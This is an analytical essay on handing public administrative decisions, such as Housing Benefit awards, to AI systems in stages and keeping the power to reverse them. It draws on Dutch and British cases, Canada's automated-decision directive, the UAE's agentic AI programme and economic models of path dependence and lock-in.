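# Handing Public Administrative Decisions to AI Systems in Stages, and Keeping the Power to Take Them Back

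## What is handed over and what taking it back means

An administrative decision is a binding decision by a public body in an individual case, such as when a council grants a housing benefit, a licensing office refuses a permit, or a tax authority fixes what someone owes. Large agencies make millions of these decisions. Computers have helped with this work since the 1960s, at first mainly by storing records and printing letters. Governments are now moving from software that helps officials decide towards AI systems that make the decisions. In a handover, a public body gives an AI system part or all of the work of making a class of administrative decisions. The handover can be small (the system sorts incoming claims) or complete (no official sees a claim unless somebody objects). A careful public body will want to know beforehand whether it can take the work back.

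The law behind a decision determines how much judgement there is to hand over. Some rules leave no choice. In the Netherlands, for example, everyone who exceeds the speed limit by 15 kilometres an hour owes the same fine. Other rules let the decision-maker choose between several lawful outcomes, and this freedom is called discretion. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, compares the word's use in law and other disciplines and finds that it has wider senses too. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how discretion worked in the Dutch student grants office before it was computerised. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department, seeing a student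 arrive by car, might conclude that he could pay for his own education. Discretion let officials fit the grant to the person, but it also let them act on prejudices about girls.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Housing Benefit in England shows where software can be used in administrative decisions. Local councils pay it to tenants on low incomes, under national rules from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The scheme is shrinking, and DWP's *Housing Benefit adjudication circulars 2026* (2026) include one on its closure for people of working age. But the steps in a claim are easy to follow.

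When a tenant applies for housing benefit, council staff establish the rent, household and income, calculate the award, and notify everyone the decision affects, sometimes including the landlord, as the housing charity Shelter explains in *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*. Much of this is arithmetic, and people get it wrong. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Huntingdonshire District Council (25 000 200)*, the council received a claim in early May 2024, wrongly applied a size rule for social housing, and had to correct the award again in late September because it had not counted the full rent. Software is well suited to calculating the award, but less suited to the council's next task in the same case, which was to find out whether another council had placed the tenant in the property.

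Software is also used after the award. The DWP sends councils lists of claims to review, and Redditch Borough Council's *Housing Benefit Accuracy Review* tells residents that a risk model picked the claimants most likely to have had a change in their circumstances. The model does not decide entitlement, but a claimant on the list has to complete a review. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, on the reviews of pension-age claims for 2026/27, warns that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who does not finish within a month. Under an indicator in DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025), the department also compares the reductions each council makes with the figure it expects, based on the estimated risk that claims have changed.

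A claimant can ask the council to reconsider a decision, normally within one month. At Newcastle City Council, a different member of staff does the check, according to *Appeal a Housing Benefit decision*. The claimant can also appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the council and whose ruling the council must follow. According to Shelter, the usual time limit for this appeal is one month and the absolute limit is 13 months. A claimant can ask the council to correct an official error at any time, and can complain to the ombudsman about delay or bad handling. However, Trafford Council's *Appeals and reconsidering Housing Benefit decisions* lists suspension of payments among the decisions that a claimant cannot appeal. The risk model therefore affects people where their right of appeal is weakest, and an audit that checked only who signs the award would miss this effect.

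### Who really decides

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole supplied the standard terms for this gap between signing a decision and controlling it. Their 1997 paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

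Their model makes the mechanism exact. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises faster and faster as E grows. The subordinate is informed with probability e. If the superior is informed, she takes her preferred option, worth B to her. If she is not and he is, she adopts his proposal, which is worth on average only a share α of B. Her expected payoff is

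E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate's proposal determines the decision with probability (1 − E)·e. If, for illustration, an official has time to study one file in ten and the system has a proposal ready for every file, the system's proposals determine nine outcomes in ten, although the official signs all ten. With α above zero, an uninformed superior does better by approving the proposal than by guessing at an alternative, so telling her to be more vigilant changes little unless she also gets more time or better information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and an office with a backlog has both.

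The model does not fit software perfectly, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private interests and decides how hard to work, whereas a benefits system has no career interests. The part about information still applies if α is read as the degree to which the system's proposals match what a well-informed official would want. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, extends the point to framing, arguing that a system that selects the options and presents the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. An official who signs every recommendation has kept formal authority but may have lost real authority, and the signature alone is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

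### Four stages and three kinds of bureaucracy

A handover can pass through four stages.

- Shadow running: the system produces decisions that staff record and compare with the officials' own, and that have no effect on anyone.
- Recommendation: the system proposes an outcome and an official decides each case.
- Decision with human review of a sample: the system's output goes out as the decision, and officials check some of the cases.
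- Decision without routine human review: an official looks at a case only when something brings it up, usually an objection from the person concerned.

The Dutch student grants office suggests that control can pass to a computer while officials still formally approve its recommendations. The formal handover comes later, when most people start to receive decisions that no official has approved. The office's first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored data and printed the officers' decisions. Each automated step required the office to standardise the one before it, and by the early 1980s the officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". A new Student Finance Act followed in 1986. Form processors replaced the allocating officers, the computer produced the decision without any input from them,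 and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Bovens and Zouridis use this history to distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the people concerned and decide their cases with ample discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through electronic forms and decision trees, which leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff do not routinely handle individual cases. They design and link the systems, manage production, run the help desk and answer objections. Some discretion remains, because somebody has to turn the statute into code and decide what its vague terms mean. The administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student finance system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. An official who made the same mistake would have misapplied the rules only in her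 own cases.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites Dutch work from 2007 by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in such agencies kept some freedom of interpretation, but that it was now hidden from their managers. The paper adds that staff can still influence a result through what they enter. Still, it reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year.

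The remaining tax returns went to officials because fraud-risk rules had set them aside. Reviewing these returns does not show how often the system errs on returns that nobody suspects, as reviewing a random sample would.

### Three senses of taking back

People who ask whether a handover is reversible may mean any of three things. Revocability is the legal power to end the handover. Practical reversibility is the ability to keep making decisions lawfully and on time once the system is off. This requires fallback capacity, which is the staff, skills, records and tools to decide without the system. Redress means finding and correcting wrong decisions already made and compensating the people they harmed.

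Dutch traffic fines show that a handover can be legally revocable yet hard to reverse in practice, with less redress for the people affected. Until 1990 a speeding case could pass through a police officer, a public prosecutor and a judge, each of whom weighed the circumstances. The legislature then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, and at the same time a large information system came into use. Cameras recorded number plates, and a new central agency turned the files into fines without human intervention. The handover was revocable because a later legislature could repeal the law. Reversing it in practice would have been harder. In the agency that Bovens and Zouridis describe, staff entered data, verified addresses and processed payments, but none of them made legal assessments, so any attempt to go back would have had to begin with finding people able to judge a case.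 Bovens and Zouridis report no such attempt. Redress also narrowed, because prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine when a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, though drivers could still appeal to them.

Redress can also succeed while the practice behind the error continues. In 2021 the London Borough of Wandsworth ended the Housing Benefit of a single mother of three because she had not supplied information, and she ran up more than £20,000 in rent arrears. According to The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*, the council took her to court over the arrears. Her barrister suspected that the DWP's risk model had singled her out, but nobody has established this. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination*, her only remaining option was to ask for an official-error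 review and, if the council refused, to seek judicial review. Local Government Lawyer reports that the council conceded after receiving the draft grounds for a court claim. It backdated more than £19,000 and called the episode an administrative error. She got the money with the help of legal aid and a lawyer, while the DWP's accuracy reviews continue.

The reverse also happens. In January 2024 it emerged that the DWP had stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its AI fraud detector, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Ending such a practice does not by itself help the people whose payments had already stopped. Somebody has to review their files, and the review may lead to decisions made by other agencies. Zouridis and colleagues describe how a Dutch tax assessment also sets a person's official income, which other agencies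 read from a national database when they decide on means-tested support. One wrong figure can therefore mean correcting several decisions at agencies that did not make the original mistake.

Two more terms describe how decisions become harder to take back over time. Path dependence means that early events change which later outcomes are likely or affordable. Lock-in is the strong case, in which leaving the path costs more than anyone will pay even though a better alternative exists. The Dutch fines are clearly an example of path dependence. To show that they are also an example of lock-in, someone would have to identify the better alternative and estimate the cost of switching to it.

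### What kind of system

"AI" covers very different kinds of systems, and the kind affects how well anyone can check or undo a decision. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what they make possible or impossible for officials, citizens and auditors.

Fixed-rule software applies rules that people have written in code. An auditor can read every rule, though thousands of intersecting rules may be too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. A rule that looks harmless can also do damage in practice. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of refusing a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. Errors of this kind are the easiest to repair, because once staff find the faulty rule they can correct it and rerun past cases, provided that the agency kept the inputs.

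Statistical scoring derives its rules from past cases. Experts can sometimes still inspect those rules. The tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 is a logistic regression, a formula that shows the weight given to each factor. Experts cannot inspect the rules derived by deep neural networks and similar methods, so auditors have to test the system's behaviour from outside, and the person affected receives an approximate explanation. Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants marked down CVs that referred to women's colleges, but no single rule in it contained the bias. Redress is laborious in such cases because there is no faulty line of code from which to work out who was harmed.

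Language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it, usually come from an outside supplier. The public body usually cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model, so it depends partly on that company to check or replace it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also readily produce a fluent explanation for a refusal, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this text need not reflect the actual basis of the output. A file of generated reasons may therefore look like a good record but be of little use to a tribunal.

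Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes this as a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. Checking a finished decision is then too late, because the system may already have queried a register, altered a record and triggered a payment. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that officials must be able to monitor and interrupt the system while it runs. Undoing its work means tracing each step, possibly through several agencies. Public examples remain few. The one Rystrøm and colleagues give, Estonia's Bürokratt, is a chatbot that is meant to coordinate the AI agents of different agencies but does not yet do so.

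### How far governments have gone, and the case for going further

Official surveys cover many public bodies but give little detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reports in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) that 35 of 36 member governments use AI in at least one area of their work, and 27 use it in public services. The data cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States. Governments used generative AI mainly for drafting, search and summaries. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey of 87 British public bodies, in which 37% had deployed AI and about 70% were piloting or planning it. Mark and Morison also warn of under-reporting, noting that only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch public bodies reported appeared in the public register.

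None of these figures counts administrative decisions, so a government with one chatbot and a government that assesses taxes by machine both register as users. The Dutch figures for child benefit and tax are older but more informative. They show that some agencies ordinarily made decisions without routine human review well before language models. The new prospect is extending this practice to decisions that nobody could reduce to fixed rules.

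The first argument for doing so is speed. The OECD argues that AI raises productivity and that failing to adopt it carries its own risks. It cites a Brazilian system that screens public procurement and helped cut the processing of audits from 400 days to 8. That system does not decide anyone's benefits, but faster processing would also appeal to someone who has waited from May to September for a correct award. The second argument is consistency. Bovens and Zouridis, who have doubts about system-level bureaucracy, note that an expert system does not consider whether the applicant came by car, as an official looking out of the window might. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. This evidence concerns fixed-rule software and does not necessarily apply to language models.

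The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to the Housing Benefit risk model because of the scale of its errors. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) compares the model's record with the pilot used to justify it. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. Over three years of real use, according to a Guardian report quoted in the AI Incident Database, two-thirds of the flagged claims proved legitimate, and officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing. By the DWP's figures for 2021/22, however, each pound spent on full case reviews returned £2.71. These findings can both be true, because a review scheme can save more than it costs if the errors it finds are large enough, even when most of the people under review had done nothing wrong. Spread over more than 200,000 people, the wasted checks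 cost the state at most about £22 each. Neither calculation includes the burden on claimants, who face a form, a one-month deadline and the threat of suspension.

The second objection is opacity. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that people cannot effectively challenge a decision whose logic nobody can show them. Institutions that might make up for this are uncommon. Of the 36 governments in the OECD survey, 11 audit AI systems after deployment and 8 have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints about them. Ordinary appeal rights remain, but they depend on a person noticing that something is wrong and objecting in time. In a system-level bureaucracy, an official may not read the case until that person objects.

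## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and in what order

A public body does better to sort its decisions before anyone has committed money or reputation to a particular system. If it starts from a supplier's product, it tends to automate whatever the product does well. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for Canadian federal departments. Its guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, tells departments to consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. The lawyers can establish whether the programme has the legal power to automate the decision (some statutes forbid it or attach conditions) and whether a supplier's trade secrets would prevent the department from testing the system.

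A whole service is usually too broad to label suitable or unsuitable for handing over to an AI system. Housing Benefit alone involves calculating awards, establishing the facts about a household, picking claims for review and suspending payments. Software that calculates awards well may do the other tasks badly.

### Six criteria

Rules settle some cases completely and others hardly at all. An agency can test this at little expense by giving the same fifty files to several officials working separately and counting how often they agree. If they disagree, the law may be vague or the facts may be hard to establish, and software helps little with either problem.

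A wrong decision can harm the applicant or other people, or cost the public money, so the authority has to consider wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) observe that a postal service might accept slightly more missorted letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but that the same trade would be different for safety risks on an offshore oil rig.

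A harm's size does not determine whether anyone can undo it. A tax office can repay a large overcharge with interest, but someone who loses a smaller benefit at the wrong moment can lose her home, as the threatened eviction in Wandsworth showed. Reversibility therefore depends on how soon the decision is corrected. If a tenant faces eviction after three months and a review takes six, the right to a review does not make the harm reversible.

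High volume increases both the gain from automation and the harm from a fault. A 1% error rate means two wrong decisions a year in an office that makes 200, and 10,000 in an office that makes a million. A software fault also tends to affect the same kind of person every time. But high volume makes testing easier. The small office would have to check every case for more than a year to tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one with reasonable confidence.

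Some decisions are easy to check later. An auditor can establish whether a council counted the rent correctly. A refused permit can't be checked in the same way, because the applicant never had the chance to keep or break its conditions. The authority therefore learns about wrongly granted permits but not wrongly refused ones, and a system trained on its records may repeat the undetected mistakes.

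The likelihood of an appeal matters most in the final stage of a handover, when routine human review has ended. Suppose an agency makes N decisions, gets a share e of them wrong, and the people affected successfully challenge a share a of the wrong ones. The number of wrong decisions left standing is

N·e·(1 − a).

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, and one in ten errors is successfully challenged, it corrects 200 decisions and leaves 1,800 wrong. A low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good, or that recipients are too ill, poor or frightened to object. Hardly anyone appeals against a decision that wrongly favours them, so the agency has to look for those errors itself.

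Severe and irreversible harm is better treated as a reason to keep the final decision with an official until there is strong evidence for handing it over. The authority can use the remaining criteria to help decide how much testing a system needs and how quickly to proceed. If all six criteria were combined into one total, a large saving on a high-volume decision could offset a severe harm that nobody can undo.

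### Canada's directive and its four levels

Canada has made a sorting procedure binding on its federal departments. The government launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as systems that make them, so it applies to a tool that only recommends. The directive's 2023 text excludes systems in test environments, so shadow running would fall outside it as long as the output affects nobody.

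A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final result. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A system can score up to 169 risk points: 55 for its data, 52 for its impact on people and the environment, 8 for the type of decision, and 54 for the project, the system and the algorithm together. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

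The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat serves, issued the latest amendments on 24 June 2025. The Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* mentions greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. According to the Secretariat's guide of May 2026, the version now in force still requires stricter peer review and more human involvement at higher levels. Legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes and recourse for the people affected apply at every level.

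The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November 2024 draft of the amendments, sets out the requirements for each level. The adopted wording may differ in places.

| Level | Effects of the decision | Who decides | Peer review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; easily reversible and brief | The system may decide; people check quality and can override it | None | Assistant deputy minister |
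| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | As for Level I | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

Under the draft, every level also requires a public notice and a general explanation of how the system works. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service must receive the reasons, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officials used it. Levels III and IV add recurring staff training. For peer review at Levels II to IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting people from affected groups where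 possible.

The draft also removed the 2023 text's requirement for continuity plans for the higher levels in case the system became unavailable. An auditor should check whether the adopted text includes this requirement, because a human who signs each decision may still be unable to do the work without the system.

Reversibility carries less weight in the scoring than in the definitions. In a 2024 copy of the guide by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, reversibility and expected duration distinguish the levels. The current guide lists them alongside the system's context and the risks of its data. A decision with the maximum score for impact and type would have 60 of the 169 points (36%), which is Level II. A human would have to make the final decision only if other areas added more than 25 points. No system can reach Level IV without points for its data, however irreversible its decisions,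 because the other areas total only 114 points (67%). In practice, a system with such serious effects will usually process sensitive personal data, so it will score some of those points.

Two scoring rules need similar care. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. A system at 56% would then drop to 48%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer require a human to make the final decision. Audit trails and consultation reduce some risks, but they do not restore a lost home or job. The guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which lowers the score on the risk questions. An authority that borrows the questionnaire would be safer choosing the highest-scoring option on those questions until it knows the answer.

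The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps to order the Employment Insurance workload give it 30 points and place it at Level I, the lowest level. Under the rules of the time, it needed no peer review or public notice. The tool gives priority to active claims. It does not decide who is entitled to a benefit, but it can affect how long somebody waits.

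### The Emirates' 50% target

The United Arab Emirates announced its target before publishing its method for sorting decisions. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that the government would convert 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, and will phase the rollout, continuously assessing performance and impact.

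The cabinet approved the first services in May. The Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* groups them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, but does not name them. Each minister or head of a federal body leads a team that sets targets and indicators, and a training programme is to reach 80,000 employees. The first agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer happiness and technical support, according to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*. Tax auditing is the closest of these to an administrative decision, but the article does not specify whether the agent only picks taxpayers for audit or also works out what they owe.

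In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that about 70% of government services have some tolerance for AI. In the other 30%, he said, the risk of a mistake is too high, so the government is "not even looking at them". He called any effect on a person's livelihood a red line and gave some document renewals as an example of lower risk. The red line is a veto, which Canada's point system lacks. It would be more useful if the government published a list of the services it covers. For example, a tax audit can threaten a small trader's livelihood, and the minister did not explain which side of the line it falls on.

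The percentages are also hard to interpret. A share of services gives the same weight to a rarely used licence as to a benefit that thousands of people claim. The unit has changed too, from "sectors, services, and operations" in April to operations, services and tasks in August, when WAM (2026), the state news agency, reported on a workshop about the programme. If the target and the 70% refer to the same list of services, the government must convert five out of every seven that it considers tolerant. Ministers who expect to be judged on speed have a reason to overstate how tolerant a service is.

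The safeguards are more specific. Gulf News reports that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that AI systems and people audit the logs continuously. The logged actions would help staff trace what an agent did to a person's record. The logged reasoning is less reliable evidence, given Rystrøm and colleagues' warning about generated explanations. Design rules the government issued for these services in August require the assistant to get the customer's approval before it acts, pass exceptional cases to an employee, and let the customer object or make corrections, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026).

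So far the public record consists of plans, approvals, training, guidance and the launch of the first agents. The official announcements and press reports give no error rates, processing times, numbers of objections or counts of decisions that agents made without an official. The only source for the logging is the minister's description. A lack of results is unsurprising six months into a two-year programme, but it means that other governments that feel pressure to keep up can judge the programme only by its ambitions.

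### Whether automation would work at all

A decision can be low-risk and still unsuitable for automation. Coglianese and Lai set out four preconditions and advise public administrators not to automate unless they can meet each one at least minimally.

- Resources: the agency needs money and skilled people to build, test, maintain and oversee the system, as well as secure computing.
- A precise goal: machine learning needs a mathematically defined objective. If the goal is fairness, somebody has to define it and state how much accuracy the agency will give up for it, with enough direction from the statute.
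- Data: the agency needs many comparable past cases in digital form. A DNA comparison meets this condition, but the question of whether a particular defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular crossing does not.
- External validity: the past cases must resemble those the system will meet. A model that forecasts employment well in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic.

The conditions on goals and data suit systems trained for one task. An office can now use a general language model without defining an objective or collecting training data. But to test the model, the office still needs a definition of a correct decision and a set of cases with known answers.

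An agency that meets the preconditions should then ask whether automation improves on the status quo. Coglianese and Lai suggest comparing accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, along with the effects on users and society. This comparison could weaken the case for any permanent veto, because officials also make irreversible mistakes. If a system wrongly refused fewer people than they did, keeping the officials would cause more harm. That argument is good where the evidence exists, but evidence about refusals is especially hard to collect because nobody sees what the refused applicants would have done. The case for leaving the final decision to an official is strongest while that comparison is missing.

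### Three decisions compared

The details vary from country to country, but three typical decisions show how the criteria work together.

| Criterion | Renewing a parking permit | Reassessing a disability benefit | Refusing a residence permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules settle the case | Nearly always | Partly | Sometimes |
| Harm from an error | A fine and some inconvenience | Lost income, perhaps lost care | Loss of a job, home or life with family |
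| Chance of undoing it | Good | Good for the money, poor for its consequences | Poor once the person has left |
| Volume | High | Often high | Varies widely |
| Checking later | Easy, against registers | Difficult; assessors disagree | Very difficult |
| Likelihood of appeal | Fair; a fine alerts the driver | Uncertain; illness gets in the way | Strong motive, serious obstacles |

Parking permits are a sensible place to start. The council checks an address, a vehicle and a payment, and it can refund a fine if it makes a mistake. Even here, an applicant may be halfway through a house move or need the permit to care for a relative. The system could renew permits when all the records match and send other applications to staff, so that at first only officials refuse applications.

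Disability benefit is harder because eligibility usually depends on how an illness or impairment affects a person's life. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that the results of American disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. This strengthens the case for automation, since an applicant's income should not depend on which official decides the claim, but a system trained on those decisions would learn from inconsistent answers. For people whose condition fluctuates, last year's evidence may also be inaccurate. Software could reasonably collect records and identify people whose condition will not improve, so that the agency need not reassess them. An official would decide any reduction in benefit, which the Emirates' red line would also prevent an AI agent from deciding.

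An authority should hand over refusals of residence permits last, if at all. A refused applicant may have to leave a job and a family, and winning an appeal from abroad may not restore either. Some refusals follow from a clear rule, such as a filing deadline, while others depend on whether an official believes a marriage is genuine. Approvals pose less danger to the applicant, so an authority might automate the clearest of them first. It would then need to check a random sample, since applicants are unlikely to appeal against mistaken approvals, and make sure officials did not treat a file as suspicious merely because the system had not approved it.

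Both of the harder areas already have some automation. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists assessments of a disability benefit tool at Veterans Affairs and of tools that help process applications from privately sponsored refugees. Helping to process an application and refusing it need separate assessments, even when the same software is used for both.

### Starting with the easy cases

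The safe starting point is a decision that is both simple and easy to correct, such as whether to grant a parking permit. Early mistakes do limited harm, staff learn to run and correct the system, and applicants with simple cases get quicker answers. Simplicity alone doesn't make a decision safe to hand over, because a residence application that arrives one day late may be easy to decide but ruinous for the applicant if refused.

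Success with such cases supports only a narrow conclusion. If a system renews 3,000 parking permits and a full check finds no errors, the authority can be 95% confident that the true error rate for similar renewals is below about 0.1%. It learns nothing about the error rate for disability benefit, and little about the rate for the unusual parking permits that staff handled themselves. This is again the problem of external validity, because the authority deliberately chose test cases unlike the ones it left out.

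The same thing can happen within a single benefit. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 claims are easy, and the system gets 1% of those wrong, making 80 errors. If the authority then extends it to the 2,000 complicated claims and it gets 20% of those wrong, the total rises to 480. The overall error rate is still only 4.8%, but five-sixths of the errors now fall on people with complicated claims. Officials might do no better on those claims, but the authority cannot tell from the 1% figure and has to measure how often both officials and the system get them wrong.

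Agencies also need a way to identify the easy cases. If software does the sorting, a complicated claim that it misclassifies as simple will receive the least human scrutiny. Officials can detect these errors by drawing a random sample of the claims labelled easy and deciding them afresh, without seeing the system's answer.

An authority can therefore automate simple cases while it shadow-runs the system on difficult ones. This takes up officials' time, but it produces evidence about the difficult cases before the system's decisions on them affect anyone. It also gives the authority a reason to keep officials who can decide such cases, whose skills may be eroding as easy work disappears. A ministry with a 50% target and a two-year deadline is likely to automate its easy services first and reach the harder ones near the deadline, when most of its evidence comes from the easy ones.

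## Finding the early choices that will bind later ones

An authority that starts by handing AI its parking permit decisions may commit itself to more than it realizes. In the first few months it decides how to store each file, which other offices may read the results, and how much of the expected saving to promise the finance ministry. Those choices may still be in force ten years later, when it hands over decisions on disability benefit. They can easily get less attention than the choice of algorithm, although the algorithm may be easier to replace.

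An authority needs to know how path dependence arises in order to find the early choices that will bind later ones. Economists have worked out one mechanism in detail.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and later in a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and choose between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur introduces the idea with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, every driver has good reason to use it.

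Suppose that the adopters are public agencies buying software to decide benefit claims, and that half of them prefer design A and half prefer design B. An agency gets 10 points of value from the design it prefers and 8 from the other. It gets 1 more point for each agency that already uses the same design, because earlier users have found faults and trained staff whom it can hire. If n_A agencies have adopted A and n_B have adopted B, an agency that prefers B compares

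10 + n_B (for design B) with 8 + n_A (for design A).

An agency that prefers B takes A only if A leads by more than two. If the totals are equal, it follows its own preference. So once either design leads by three, every later agency takes that design and the lead keeps growing.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, depending on which kind of agency arrives next. A random walk of this kind takes an average of 3 × 3 = 9 steps to get three away from its starting point, so it takes nine adoptions on average to determine which design every later agency will choose. In a quarter of cases, the first three agencies prefer the same design, and three adoptions are enough.

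The result depends heavily on how much each earlier adopter adds to a system's value. The lead has to exceed the strength of the preference (2 points here) divided by that amount. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.1 of a point, the lead must reach 21, which takes 441 adoptions on average. Many countries have fewer agencies than that doing the same work, so both designs would probably survive. An authority should therefore ask how much it gains from using the same system as its neighbours before it assumes that early adopters have already determined its choice.

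Arthur draws four conclusions about choice under increasing returns: nobody can predict the winner, even with full knowledge of what each adopter wants; small early events do not average out; the outcome may be inefficient; and the outcome becomes steadily harder to change. When A leads by three, a 1-point subsidy is enough to bring the next agency that prefers B back to B, but when A leads by 30, the subsidy has to be 28 points.

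Inefficiency can arise even if all agencies have the same preferences. Suppose every agency initially gets 10 points from A and 8 from B, but each adoption of A adds 1 point to its value and each adoption of B adds 2. The first agency sensibly takes A, and so does every agency after it. After twenty adoptions, A is worth 30 to the next agency. If the first twenty had taken B, B would now be worth 48. But B has no users and is still worth 8, so nobody switches.

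The model leaves out several features of government. Its adopters cannot wait, do not consult each other, and never switch, whereas a ministry can choose for all its agencies at once. It also has no suppliers who set prices. A supplier that took 3 points off the price of design A for the first three agencies would win all of them, whatever their preferences, and every later agency would then pay the full price for A. A generous pilot offer is therefore worth examining as a possible attempt to gain a lead.

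Arthur adds that the most common real case fits none of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, the users and the surrounding equipment have adapted to the technology. He gives the narrow gauge of British railways as an example. An agency can get into this position without any other adopters if its forms, training and neighbouring systems all develop around the software it bought first.

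### Why public bodies are prone to it

The political scientist Paul Pierson brought these arguments into the study of government. His *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) restricts the term path dependence to processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates them with an urn that starts with one black ball and one red. Each time someone draws a ball, they return it and add another of the same colour. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from 50% to 67%. If the urn later holds fifty of each, the next draw raises it only to about 50.5%. The proportions eventually stabilise at a level that depends largely on the early draws.

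Pierson gives four reasons why politics is especially prone to such processes. One is that much political activity is collective, so the value of a change depends on whether others make it too. A benefits office, for example, cannot sensibly abandon a data standard that the tax office still uses. Another is that politics works through formal institutions that resist change, and a statute usually takes longer to replace than a program.

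People with political authority can also use it to increase their advantage over others. If the unit that runs a government's main decision system also writes the technical standards, it can write them so that no rival system complies. Political processes and their results are also often ambiguous. An agency that wrongly refuses permits may see no sign of its mistake, such as the falling sales that might alert a firm, so a poor system can last for years because nobody can show that it is poor.

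### When a lasting choice is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a choice can be lasting without being wrong. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and argue that only the third is a real failure. An agency choosing a decision system could end up with any of the three.

- First degree: the choice lasts, but it was as good as any other. The agency picks one of two equally good systems because a deputy director has used it before. Ten years later a switch would be expensive, but there is no reason to make one.
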